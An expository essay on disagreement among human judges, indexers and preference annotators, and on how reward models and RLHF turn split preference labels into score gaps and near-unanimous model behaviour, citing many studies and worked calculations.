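Agreement between the judges is a poor guide to whether the ranking stayed the same. Wallis and Thom's judges agreed more than any others in the table, but theirs was the only test in which the ranking changed.

The stability also applies only to comparisons. In her lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees warns that a system's absolute score changes when the assessor changes, and that even people cannot reach perfect precision and recall. Urbano, Marrero and colleagues (2012), in *Overview of EIREX 2010*, cite her estimate of the practical limit, which is about 65% precision at 65% recall when one assessor's choices are graded against another's. A search system that scores 65% against one person's judgments may therefore be doing as well as a second person would.

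Urbano and colleagues ran a similar test on 24 search systems that their students had built. Two people had judged the documents for each of 17 topics, and the researchers assembled 1,000 panels by picking one of the two at random for each topic. They compared the resulting rankings by Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau averaged 0.926, so changing the panel typically reversed about ten of the 276 pairs, and none of the reversals was statistically significant.

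### Why averages survive and single labels do not

Averaged over every possible judge, a hypothetical search engine X scores 10 points higher than engine Y on every request. On a single request, one judge's choices move that gap up or down, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, Y will score higher on 31% of requests.

Now let a different judge handle each of 50 requests. Some judges favour X and others Y, so their shifts partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average gap falls to 20/√50, or 2.8 points. Y then has almost no chance of winning overall. The table gives the chance that the worse engine comes out ahead:

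| Number of requests | X better by 10 points | X better by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 46% |
| 7 | 9% | 40% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 24% |

Adding requests doesn't make the individual labels any less disputed. If two judges accept equal numbers of documents, and both accept 30% of the documents that either accepts, each rejects 54% of what the other accepts. A ranking of whole systems can be sound even when many of the labels used to produce it are doubtful. A reward model is more vulnerable to doubtful labels because it has to score single responses.

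Some of the judges' differences also affect every system alike. Urbano and colleagues found that when a panel raised one system's score, the other systems' scores tended to rise too. A lenient judge raises all the scores without changing how the systems rank.

Most of the exceptions involve too little averaging. Burgin found many noticeable differences on individual requests, although the averages over all 100 hardly changed. Wallis and Thom used only seven requests and compared two techniques with similar scores, conditions close to those of the 40% cell in the table. Urbano and colleagues also scored their systems by a measure that depends only on the rank of the first relevant document. On that measure, tau averaged 0.739 and fell as low as 0.464, because a single disputed label can change a system's whole score for a topic.

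In a later study, from 2001, Voorhees asked assessors to separate highly relevant web pages from merely relevant ones. The systems best at retrieving the first group were not the best at retrieving the second. Here the ranking changed because the standard of relevance changed. The two rankings measure different abilities, so testing the systems on more requests would not make the rankings agree.

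Harter dismissed the early experiments on similar grounds, because they did not involve real users with real needs. Averaging removes random differences between judges, but not a preference they all share. In the example, suppose every judge gave Y an extra 15 points for retrieving longer documents, which the users don't want. Y would lead by 5 points on average, and each additional request would make the wrong result more certain. Swapping one judge for another would not reveal the problem.

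### Programs trained on several indexers' terms

Researchers use terms chosen by human indexers both to train indexing software, such as MEDLINE's, and to grade it.

Medelyan built a program called Maui that finds possible thesaurus terms in a document and selects which to keep. It learns from documents that people have indexed, using clues such as how often a term occurs and how early it first appears. Medelyan and Witten (2008), in *Domain-independent automatic keyphrase indexing with small training sets*, had already described a method that needed few indexed documents because it also used information in the thesaurus.

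Medelyan used 30 agricultural documents that six professionals at the Food and Agriculture Organization had each indexed. She trained Maui on 29 of them and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each document. Maui's average consistency with the professionals was 27% by Rolling's measure. When she trained it instead on 30 documents from a collection with only one set of terms per document, it reached about 24% on the same test. It needed about 400 of those documents to approach 27%.

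Six people indexing 29 documents make 174 lists of terms, so the smaller collection also required fewer lists than the 400 documents. Medelyan concludes that it is better to collect several people's terms for each document, though using more documents can make up for having only one list each. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the first method, because the same six people supplied both the examples and the answers. The 30 documents were also more varied, which Medelyan says partly explains the result.

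Maui's training labels were yes or no. A term counted as correct if any of the six indexers had assigned it, so a term that one indexer chose had the same label as a term that all six chose. Researchers could instead use the number of indexers who chose a term as its degree of correctness, much as Zunde and Dexter did to measure consistency. The program would then learn to predict how widely indexers would accept a term, which should help it rank terms.

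Having several lists also makes the program's score easier to interpret. The six professionals were on average 38.7% consistent with each other, so Maui's 27% was below their level but much closer to it than to a perfect score. With a different selection of clues, Maui reached 29.6%. On seven of the 30 documents, it was more consistent with the professionals than they were with each other. In another test, 15 teams of students chose Wikipedia article titles as index terms for 20 computer science papers. The teams were on average 30.5% consistent with each other, and Maui was 30.1% consistent with them.

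A program can match human consistency and still make different kinds of mistakes from people. One of the agricultural documents was about how a shortage of phosphorus limits microbes in tropical forests. All six professionals assigned "Phosphorus" and "Tropical rain forests", and Maui assigned neither. It did assign the similar terms "Tropical forests" and "Rain forests", but nothing on its list made up for the missing "Phosphorus". An average over pairs of lists gives that omission about the same weight as a disagreement over a minor topic. With six lists, a researcher can count the unanimous terms that a program misses and report them separately.

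### Grading against one set of terms

Recent work on much larger collections still treats the terms in an existing catalogue or index as the reference. *SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025) describes LLMs4Subjects, a competition to index the catalogue of Germany's national technical library with large language models. Entrants had to produce a ranked list of subjects for each record from its title and abstract, choosing from a vocabulary of 204,739 subjects. They had 81,937 indexed records to train on. *NBF at SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025), a paper on one of the entries, calls the library's terms "gold" labels. The organisers withheld these labels for another 27,986 records and used them for blind testing.

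The organisers also had subject specialists review the systems' output, according to *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025). A system can propose a suitable term that the library's indexer left out, as the software for the European Commission's texts often did, and matching against the catalogue alone would count that term as wrong.

Arana-Catania and colleagues give examples from the Voltaire indexes of what such a comparison misses. Their best model reached an F1 of 0.64 on one index and 0.43 on the other. On a page about bees, the professional had assigned "bees" and "anthropomorphism". The model assigned both terms and added "experimental science", which the researchers consider entirely pertinent because Voltaire discusses a man who observed bees closely for twenty years. The addition still counted as an error, which would lower F1 for that page from 1 to 0.8.

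They therefore describe their scores as lower bounds, though they did not measure how much higher a fairer score would be. The model also made obvious mistakes, such as assigning "gallantry" to a page on ancient history, apparently because Voltaire had mentioned a magazine called the *Mercure galant*.

Removing rare index entries improved the scores. For the first work, 39% of the entries appeared fewer than five times, and dropping them raised F1 from 0.64 to 0.67. Arana-Catania and colleagues caution that rare concepts can be especially valuable to scholars.

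A second professional's index of the same pages would show how the model's score of 0.67 compares with agreement between people. But even a score higher than the second professional's would not prove that the model indexed better than a person. A program trained on one indexer's work can learn that indexer's habits, including the bad ones, and so agree with the indexer more often than a competent colleague would.

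### Rankings of language models with different raters

Researchers often rank language models by asking people to compare or rate the models' responses. The search experiments suggest that such a ranking should stay the same with different raters if the gaps between models are large and the raters' differences are mostly random. Tests from 2025 and 2026 broadly support this.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares rankings of six models by crowd workers and by experts. Both groups ranked the models in the same order, but replacing one group with the other changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. From these shifts, the paper estimates that two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping ranks. When the researchers resampled the items, at least one model changed rank 28% of the time. The paper therefore attributes the identical order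 partly to luck, and to there being only six models with one large gap among them. A longer leaderboard covering the same range would have smaller gaps and more swaps.

Small gaps also make it hard to interpret differences between countries in *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested models on marketing ideas. People in Australia and the United Kingdom tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while people in the United States preferred OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in the other two countries. But the gap between the highest and lowest Bradley–Terry scores was usually below 0.3. At 0.3, the top model would beat the bottom one only about 57% of the time, so first place can change between countries even when people's choices differ only slightly.

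Adding raters helps with this kind of instability. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) tested text-to-speech systems for Indian languages. With 100 to 200 raters, rankings usually had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking from the full evaluation, though small differences in score between neighbouring systems remained uncertain. This result shows how many raters it takes to approximate the full group's opinion, but a different population might have a different opinion.

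With very few raters, one person's taste can decide the result. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated eight systems on emotionally expressive writing in several languages. Removing one annotator changed the top system in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first with one panel and last with another. The two annotators who disagreed most ranked about 19 of the 28 pairs of systems in opposite orders (tau = −0.36).

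Much of this disagreement seems to have been about emojis. Systems that used more of them had higher average ratings, and the number of emojis accounted for 79% of the variation between systems. But each additional emoji raised one annotator's rating by 0.33 points and another's by only 0.09, and had no clear effect on the third's. Rating more items would have measured each person's taste more precisely without making the three agree. In Urbano and colleagues' search test, by contrast, a class of 32 students judged 16 topics, with two students per topic, so no one student's habits could affect much of the average.

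A larger panel doesn't solve the problem when groups of people want different things. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compares model rankings across age, ethnic and political groups in the United States and the United Kingdom. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

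Age probably makes a real difference to which responses people prefer in this test. Rankings from smaller groups would move somewhat by chance, but chance should also have affected the ethnic and political groups, unless these were much larger, and their rankings moved only about half as far as those of the age groups. *Creativity Benchmark*, however, found no significant reordering by age for marketing ideas. Someone choosing a model for older users would do better to look at older people's ranking than at the overall one, however many people had contributed to it.

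## How does disagreement in preference data compare with disagreement among indexers?

Disagreement about individual pairs matters more for training a reward model than for ranking language models. It is also harder to study, because few preference datasets keep several people's labels for the same pair, as *Whose Gold?* points out.

For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels from two datasets with several annotators per pair. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs, each labelled by four annotators. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four have a graduate degree in a relevant subject and the other two are ordinary crowdworkers. All four choose the response they prefer and say whether the preference is clear or slight, or they declare a tie. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who score each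 response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and any larger difference as a significant one.

### How often annotators disagree

Annotators preferred different responses in about 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred one response and at least one other significantly preferred the alternative.

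Zhang and colleagues also report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This version of kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a slight and a clear preference for the same response count as only a small disagreement. Even so, both figures are closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

Agreement was somewhat higher in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), where three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts typically agreed on 71.4% of the pairs, with a kappa of about 0.43. Kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. MEDLINE's indexers likewise agreed more about organs and chemicals than about health care. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators had four options for each comparison. All three chose the same option 39% of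 the time, compared with 6% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.42.

Expertise doesn't remove the disagreement. *Whose Gold?* reports that the two experts on a MultiPref pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time, though many of these disagreements must involve ties, which make up about a quarter of the labels. The paper also reports that among 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

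Chance could produce this apparent difference between experts and crowds. If all four annotators had the same 82% chance of picking the better response, and nobody declared a tie, about 9% of such pairs would have opposite winners.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

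| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | What the prompt is asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | A false statement or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which response is better written | 14% | 22% |
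| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | A refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | A refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. They find that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

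This is plausible, but the method could overstate it. The researchers assigned the causes themselves, and when three of them coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the exact set of causes was moderate (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). A bigger problem is that almost any two responses differ in length or layout, so a reader can find a stylistic reason for nearly any disagreement, even one caused by an annotator clicking the wrong button. Coding some pairs on which the annotators agreed would have provided a baseline. If 38% of those pairs also differed noticeably in length, verbosity would explain much less of the disagreement than it appears to in the table.

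The row for errors concerns mistakes in the responses, so it doesn't give annotators' error rate either. An annotator who overlooks a false statement has made an error, but two annotators can both notice the statement and still disagree about how much it matters.

*Consistency is Key* (2023) shows how hard it is to work out from a text why people disagreed about it. Two experts labelled items from four language tasks, such as detecting offensive posts, as straightforward, ambiguous or subjective. Their agreement ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks, where 1 would be perfect. It would be more reliable to ask the annotators, as David and colleagues asked the indexers in Quebec.

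### Labels without a settled preference

People who debate whether indexers' disagreements are errors or legitimate differences assume that each indexer had some view of the document. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that an annotator may have no view at all, an idea they take from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers, which suggests that they had no opinion. A label produced this way is neither a mistaken report of the annotator's preference nor a legitimate minority view.

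Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence partly from PRISM, a dataset in which people score responses on a 100-point scale. One annotator three times saw an exchange in which a user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help, and scored the response 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases where someone had given identical content scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 57% of these cases. In another 32%, the annotator seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Most of the remaining cases looked like confusion about the task.

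These percentages don't show how common such labels are, because the researchers picked the 44 cases for their inconsistency. They also report that 20% of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM had scores at least 15 points apart. In more than half of those inconsistent pairs, the responses weren't identical, so different scores may have been reasonable.

The coding was partly circular too. The researchers classified all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as having no preference behind them because they had decided that nobody could plausibly have a preference about such content. Inattention could also produce scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who pass attention checks are inconsistent as well, which makes general carelessness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out occasional lapses.

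People may also fail to notice when someone else switches their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 participants to choose between responses and then explain each choice on a new page. On 200 occasions, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these switches, including one where the participant praised the accuracy of a response that called Lucifer a planet.

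This result is weaker evidence that people lack preferences than it might seem. The new page showed only one response, without its original label, so a participant could have chosen for a good reason and then forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. But the experiment shows that an annotator's written explanation is weak evidence that the label is right, since people readily explained choices they hadn't made.

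### Do annotators agree with themselves?

The studies of indexers used repeated judgments to separate lasting differences between people from random slips. Similar evidence on preference labels is scarce. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their choice in 74% of cases where they had originally called a response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, but with so few cases that gap could be due to chance.

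A repeat rate of 68% is low enough to explain a lot of disagreement between people. Ignoring ties, an annotator who has an 80% chance of picking their usual favourite would repeat their choice 68% of the time. Two such annotators with the same taste would also agree 68% of the time, which is close to the 71.4% agreement among the experts who judged research reports, though the tasks were different.

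*Consistency is Key* measured how often annotators agreed with themselves and with each other on the same items, but for four language tasks, not preferences. Sixteen people labelled the items twice, two weeks apart. They disagreed with themselves on 25.8% of items and with each other on 33.3%, so inconsistency within individuals could account for about three-quarters of the disagreement between them. The share may be lower in ordinary data, because the items were deliberately chosen from those that had divided earlier annotators.

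Iivonen's indexers also agreed with themselves more than with each other, so lasting differences between people seem to exist in both indexing and preference labeling. How much these differences contribute to disagreement over preferences is unknown, because none of these studies measured both how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other on the same preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreement reflects individual preferences therefore remains uncertain, since some of it could come from people whose choices change from one day to another.

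People may be more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated 24 pairs a second time, they gave the same rating to 16 to 19 of them, depending on the kind of similarity, and their two ratings never differed by more than one point. The test was small and used a different scale, but describing a text is closer to what indexers do than choosing between texts is.

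### Two acceptable responses and one winner

Some annotators may change their minds because they find both responses acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by letting people accept as many responses as they liked. The study had 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants independently marked each response acceptable or not.

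Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of these judgments. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each had majority support. Chua and colleagues call the additional majority-supported responses a hidden consensus, because a system that keeps only the most popular response would discard them.

The 79% figure is weak evidence that participants agreed on which responses were good, because it follows almost entirely from how often they accepted responses. They accepted 65% of all the responses. If they had accepted 65% at random, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support.

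The finding that individuals often accept several responses doesn't depend on this consensus. We can also use Chua and colleagues' counts to estimate what a forced choice would have hidden. If participants had seen only two of the three responses, picked at random, they would have found both acceptable 41% of the time, exactly one 48% of the time and neither 11% of the time. A preference label would look the same in all three cases. These prompts were about contested subjects, so both responses may be acceptable more or less often in an ordinary dataset.

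Annotators who can declare a tie often disagree about whether to do so. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the cases where two of them disagreed, one declared a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. The researchers had excluded a sixth person who agreed less with the others, which would raise these figures somewhat.

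Ties are also more common when the models are evenly matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, and reports a median tie rate of 21.1% for closely matched models, with ties becoming rarer as the gap between models grows. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) links disagreement to hesitation. Annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others.

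Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish hesitation caused by indifference from hesitation caused by conflict. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag has no reason to favour either, while someone deciding between their mother and 1,000 strangers has strong reasons on both sides. An annotator might be similarly torn over the landlord question, since response A gives practical steps and response B is more careful about the law.

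Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to a special case in which all of a person's reasons reduce to one difference in score and any indecision becomes random noise. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Simulations can't show how reliably real annotators would recognise their own indecision, but the result suggests that a forced choice discards useful information.

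### Which causes match those in indexing?

Disagreement about verbosity is the closest match to disagreement among indexers, because deciding how much detail a response should contain is much like deciding how exhaustively to index a document. The Quebec indexers who assigned two terms and 17 terms to the same report both had sensible reasons, and so can annotators who prefer shorter or longer answers. A developer can tell annotators what length to prefer, just as an agency can set a policy on exhaustivity.

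The two kinds of disagreement look different in the data, though. The indexer who assigned two terms and the one who assigned 17 still had the report's main subject in common. Two annotators who agree about everything except length may give opposite labels.

An underspecified prompt resembles an unclear purpose in indexing. One of Zhang and colleagues' prompts asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One response describes itself as a server, while the other displays a command line and waits. The better response depends on what the user wanted, just as the value of the term "Malaysia" depends on who is searching.

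But the comparison is imperfect, because two libraries can serve different users and both index correctly, whereas a prompt usually comes from one person who had something in mind. Annotators who guess differently about what that person wanted are missing information, so their disagreement doesn't necessarily reflect equally valid views. A developer could avoid the guessing by asking users to judge responses to their own prompts. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this, but they made the same choice again only 68% of the time, so knowing what the user wanted doesn't guarantee a stable label.

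Whether a term like "Malaysia" is useful also depends on what else the library holds. Flanigan and Si describe similar preferences, in which what a person wants in one case depends on what happens in others. An annotator might welcome an occasional clarifying question like the one in response B, but not one in every conversation. Indexers normally know their collection, but an annotator who sees one pair at a time cannot express such a preference.

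In both indexing and preference labelling, people may accept choices they would not have made themselves. The European Commission's reviewers accepted most of the terms that other indexers had assigned, and Chua and colleagues' Malaysian participants accepted most responses. The evidence on indexing is a little stronger, because the reviewers were professionals applying a professional standard, while the participants only had to find a response acceptable to themselves.

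Other causes of disagreement match less well. An annotator who overlooks a false statement is like the hurried indexer who adds "Rice" to the owl article, but indexing has nothing much like a disagreement over whether a response should use headings, its writing style or how to refuse a harmful request. Labels from annotators with no settled preference also have only a weak parallel, since an indexer with no opinion about "Cost analysis" can leave it out. The closest case is probably *Information Science Abstracts*, whose indexers had to assign exactly one main heading to every article, even when several seemed equally suitable.

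### Where the comparison fails

Careful indexers who follow the same rules still disagree, often because more than one answer is acceptable. Indexing differs from preference labeling in four ways that affect how well this lesson applies.

An indexer chooses from thousands of terms, several of which may suit the same document, while an annotator chooses between two responses. Some of the disagreement among indexers comes from having so many suitable terms, which makes research on indexers a weaker guide to preference data. Evidence that annotators often accept both responses therefore has to come from preference studies.

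Professional indexers learn a shared set of rules, and many use the same thesaurus every day. Annotators also receive instructions, but crowdworkers are unlikely to have comparable training. If trained indexers still disagree, we have even more reason to expect disagreement among annotators. But the indexing studies are weaker evidence that annotators' disagreement is legitimate, because some of it may come from misunderstandings that training would remove, and the studies can't show how much.

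A document can have both "Pest control" and "Cost analysis" as index terms, and a database can keep every suitable term its indexers suggest. A forced-choice preference label records only one winner, even when both responses are good. This strengthens the warning against assuming a single correct answer, but it weakens the comparison of causes, because in many disagreements between indexers, one has only left out a term that another included.

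If an indexer wrongly assigns "Rice" to the owl article, a few people searching for rice will find an irrelevant document. A mistaken preference label can affect responses that no annotator has seen, because the reward model generalises from its examples. If annotators share even a slight preference for a confident tone, optimising the model against the reward model could make it sound more and more confident. The warning that agreement doesn't guarantee quality therefore matters more for preference data than for indexing.

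Reward scores can keep rising despite this problem. Wu trained reward models after randomly reversing half of the preference labels, which removes any information about which response was better, and used them to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each prompt. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks no higher than random ones, yet the corrupted models' scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew. They were bound to rise, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four, even when the scores are meaningless.

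## What does a reward model learn from divided labels?

Annotators often disagree about pairs that a reward model represents similarly, and training turns their conflicting labels into scores. Suppose a dataset contains many pairs like the landlord one, in which response A confidently lists steps and response B asks which country the person lives in. Many annotators label these pairs, and 70% of the labels favour A.

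### From a split vote to a gap in scores

Training minimises the average loss. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to a choice of A, the average on these labels is:

loss = −0.7 ln(p) − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p is 0.7, the share of labels that favour A. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap between the two scores then gives:

rA − rB = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

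If 90% of labels favored one response, the gap between the two scores would be 2.20, and an even split would give no gap. A reward model with one score per response can therefore represent disagreement only as a smaller gap between scores.

Engineers can train on every label separately or give each pair a "soft label" of 0.7, and the best-fitting gap is the same. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove a similar result for training that draws one annotator's vote at random in each round. On average, it pursues the same objective as soft labels. (In their tests on image labels, drawing votes worked better when each image had only a few.)

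Many developers keep only the majority's choice, which widens the gap. If three annotators label each pair, at least two of them pick A with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%, and the gap becomes ln(0.784 / 0.216), about 1.29. With five annotators, the majority picks A 83.7% of the time and the gap is about 1.64. The training data looks less divided even though the annotators' opinions haven't changed. As the number of annotators per pair increases, the probability that the majority picks A approaches 100% and the gap grows without limit.

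Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) found this effect in practice in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained reward models on four datasets with split votes, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and training on soft labels produced smaller gaps than training on majority votes. Majority votes also tended to make the predicted probabilities less reliable. For a small model trained on MultiPref, using majority votes instead of soft labels lowered accuracy on PPE-Preference, a benchmark of human preferences, from 59.3% to 57.1%. It also raised the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice, from 0.236 to 0.295. A model that always predicted 50% would have done better, with a score of 0.25.

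On another benchmark, RewardBench, majority votes raised the same model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.9%. A majority vote removes random mistakes as well as minority opinions, so it may help most when one response is clearly better.

### From the gap to the language model

How far this gap changes the language model depends on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Write β for the strength of the penalty, and suppose for simplicity that the language model can only answer with A or B. Moving a little probability from B to A earns extra reward in proportion to the gap, rA − rB. It also adds to the penalty, in proportion to β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has already multiplied the odds of A. Training has nothing left to gain when the two are equal, which happens when:

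factor = exp((rA − rB) / β)

With a β of 0.1, the gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A by about 4,800. A language model that started out giving A and B equally often would end up giving B about once in 4,800 answers, although 30% of the labels favoured it. Majority votes raise the factor much further:

| Labels used for training | Gap in scores | Odds of A multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Every annotator's label | 0.85 | 4,800 |
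| Majority of three | 1.29 | 400,000 |
| Majority of five | 1.64 | 13 million |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same rule in another form, in which training takes the share of people who prefer each response and raises it to the power 1/β. They report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. At a β of 0.1, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%. A β of 1 would leave a 70/30 split unchanged if the starting model had no preference.

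Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They show that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so a better reward model would not prevent it. With no penalty, a 51/49 split would be enough to make the language model always choose A.

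The factor of 4,800 is the result of perfect training, which real training may not reach. Developers can stop training early, as Xiao and colleagues believe OpenAI has done. The final odds also depend on the starting model. If it gave B 1,000 times as often as A, the final odds would be only about five to one in favour of A.

Favouring the majority this strongly can help or harm, depending on why the labels were divided. Slocum and colleagues give an example of harm in which 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one method and 40% use another. At a β of 0.1, a model that began with no preference would try the first method about 58 times as often as the second, even on a problem that needs the second. They also point out that if people disagree only through random error, giving extra weight to the majority removes some of that error.

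### Two causes of the same labels

The 70/30 labels could come from a group in which everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 30% of the time, or equally from one in which nobody makes mistakes and 30% of people firmly prefer B. In both groups, two annotators chosen at random both pick A 49% of the time and both pick B 9% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time.

Asking more people doesn't show whether a 70/30 split comes from mistakes or from firm differences in preference, because a thousand annotators would give about 700 labels for A in either case. Asking the same people to judge the pairs again would show the difference. Annotators who slip 30% of the time would repeat their first label on only 58% of pairs, while those with firm preferences would repeat it every time.

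A forced choice can produce the same labels in a third way. Suppose 40% of people firmly prefer A and the other 60% have no preference, so they choose at random. Half of the 60% pick A, which again brings A's share to 70%.

| Source of the labels | Labels for A | Two annotators agree | Annotators agree with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A but slips 30% of the time | 70% | 58% | 58% |
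| 70% firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B | 70% | 58% | 100% |
| 40% firmly prefer A and 60% choose at random | 70% | 58% | 70% |

A reward model trained on any of these groups would learn a gap of 0.85, and the language model would then give A almost every time. That suits the people who slip, since they all prefer A, and does no harm to those with no preference. But it gives the firm minority an answer they consistently dislike.

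Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that, in general, anonymous choices between two responses reveal the average preference but not how much of the disagreement is lasting or how many people had no preference. The lasting part depends on the difference between how often annotators disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves. That difference is 42 percentage points for the firm minority and zero for the people who slip. Researchers can measure this difference by having annotators repeat some judgments, and can count the people with no preference by letting annotators decline to choose.

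Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data, and real annotators may not fit the assumptions. For example, the proof treats a person's two answers as independent once their taste is fixed. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it would seem to have a more settled preference than they do. As with indexers, lasting disagreement can also come from one person repeating the same mistake.

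Researchers can easily assume a cause of disagreement without testing for it. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability from the labels themselves. The average score is 0.646 on MultiPref and 0.617 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 means random labelling. If a method like this judges annotators by how often they agree with the others, someone who always prefers short answers in a group that prefers long ones will look unreliable, however carefully they choose.

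### Hidden differences between annotators

Divided labels also hide how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), an early analysis of what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model, such as an annotator's identity.

They imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is US financial aid for students with low incomes. Suppose leaving the grant out makes 80% of users better off by 1 point each and the other 20% worse off by 10 points each. Users would be 1.2 points better off on average if the chatbot mentioned it. But 80% of the labels would favour leaving it out, and the reward model would learn to score leaving it out 1.39 higher than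 mentioning it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the usual way of training a reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average probability that a response beats another picked at random. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit, which no method that uses only comparisons can always recover. The two rankings match if hidden differences act like the same random noise on every response, as they would if annotators only made similar slips.

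Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset of real labels that mixed two standards. Annotators had judged one part by which response was more helpful and the other by which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, the one trained only on harmlessness 4%, and the one trained on both 25%. However, the harmlessness model was no use for ordinary questions, because it picked the more helpful response only about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

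This resembles training indexing software on records from two databases with different indexing policies, without noting which database each record came from. The combined set would follow neither policy.

### How decisive are reward models on divided pairs?

If the formula for the gap described real reward models exactly, training on every label would produce small gaps for divided pairs and large ones for pairs on which annotators agreed. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley–Terry models on majority votes and on all the individual labels. For test pairs from MultiPref, they recorded the average probability that each model gave to the response it favoured:

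| How annotators had judged the pair | Trained on majority votes | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% |
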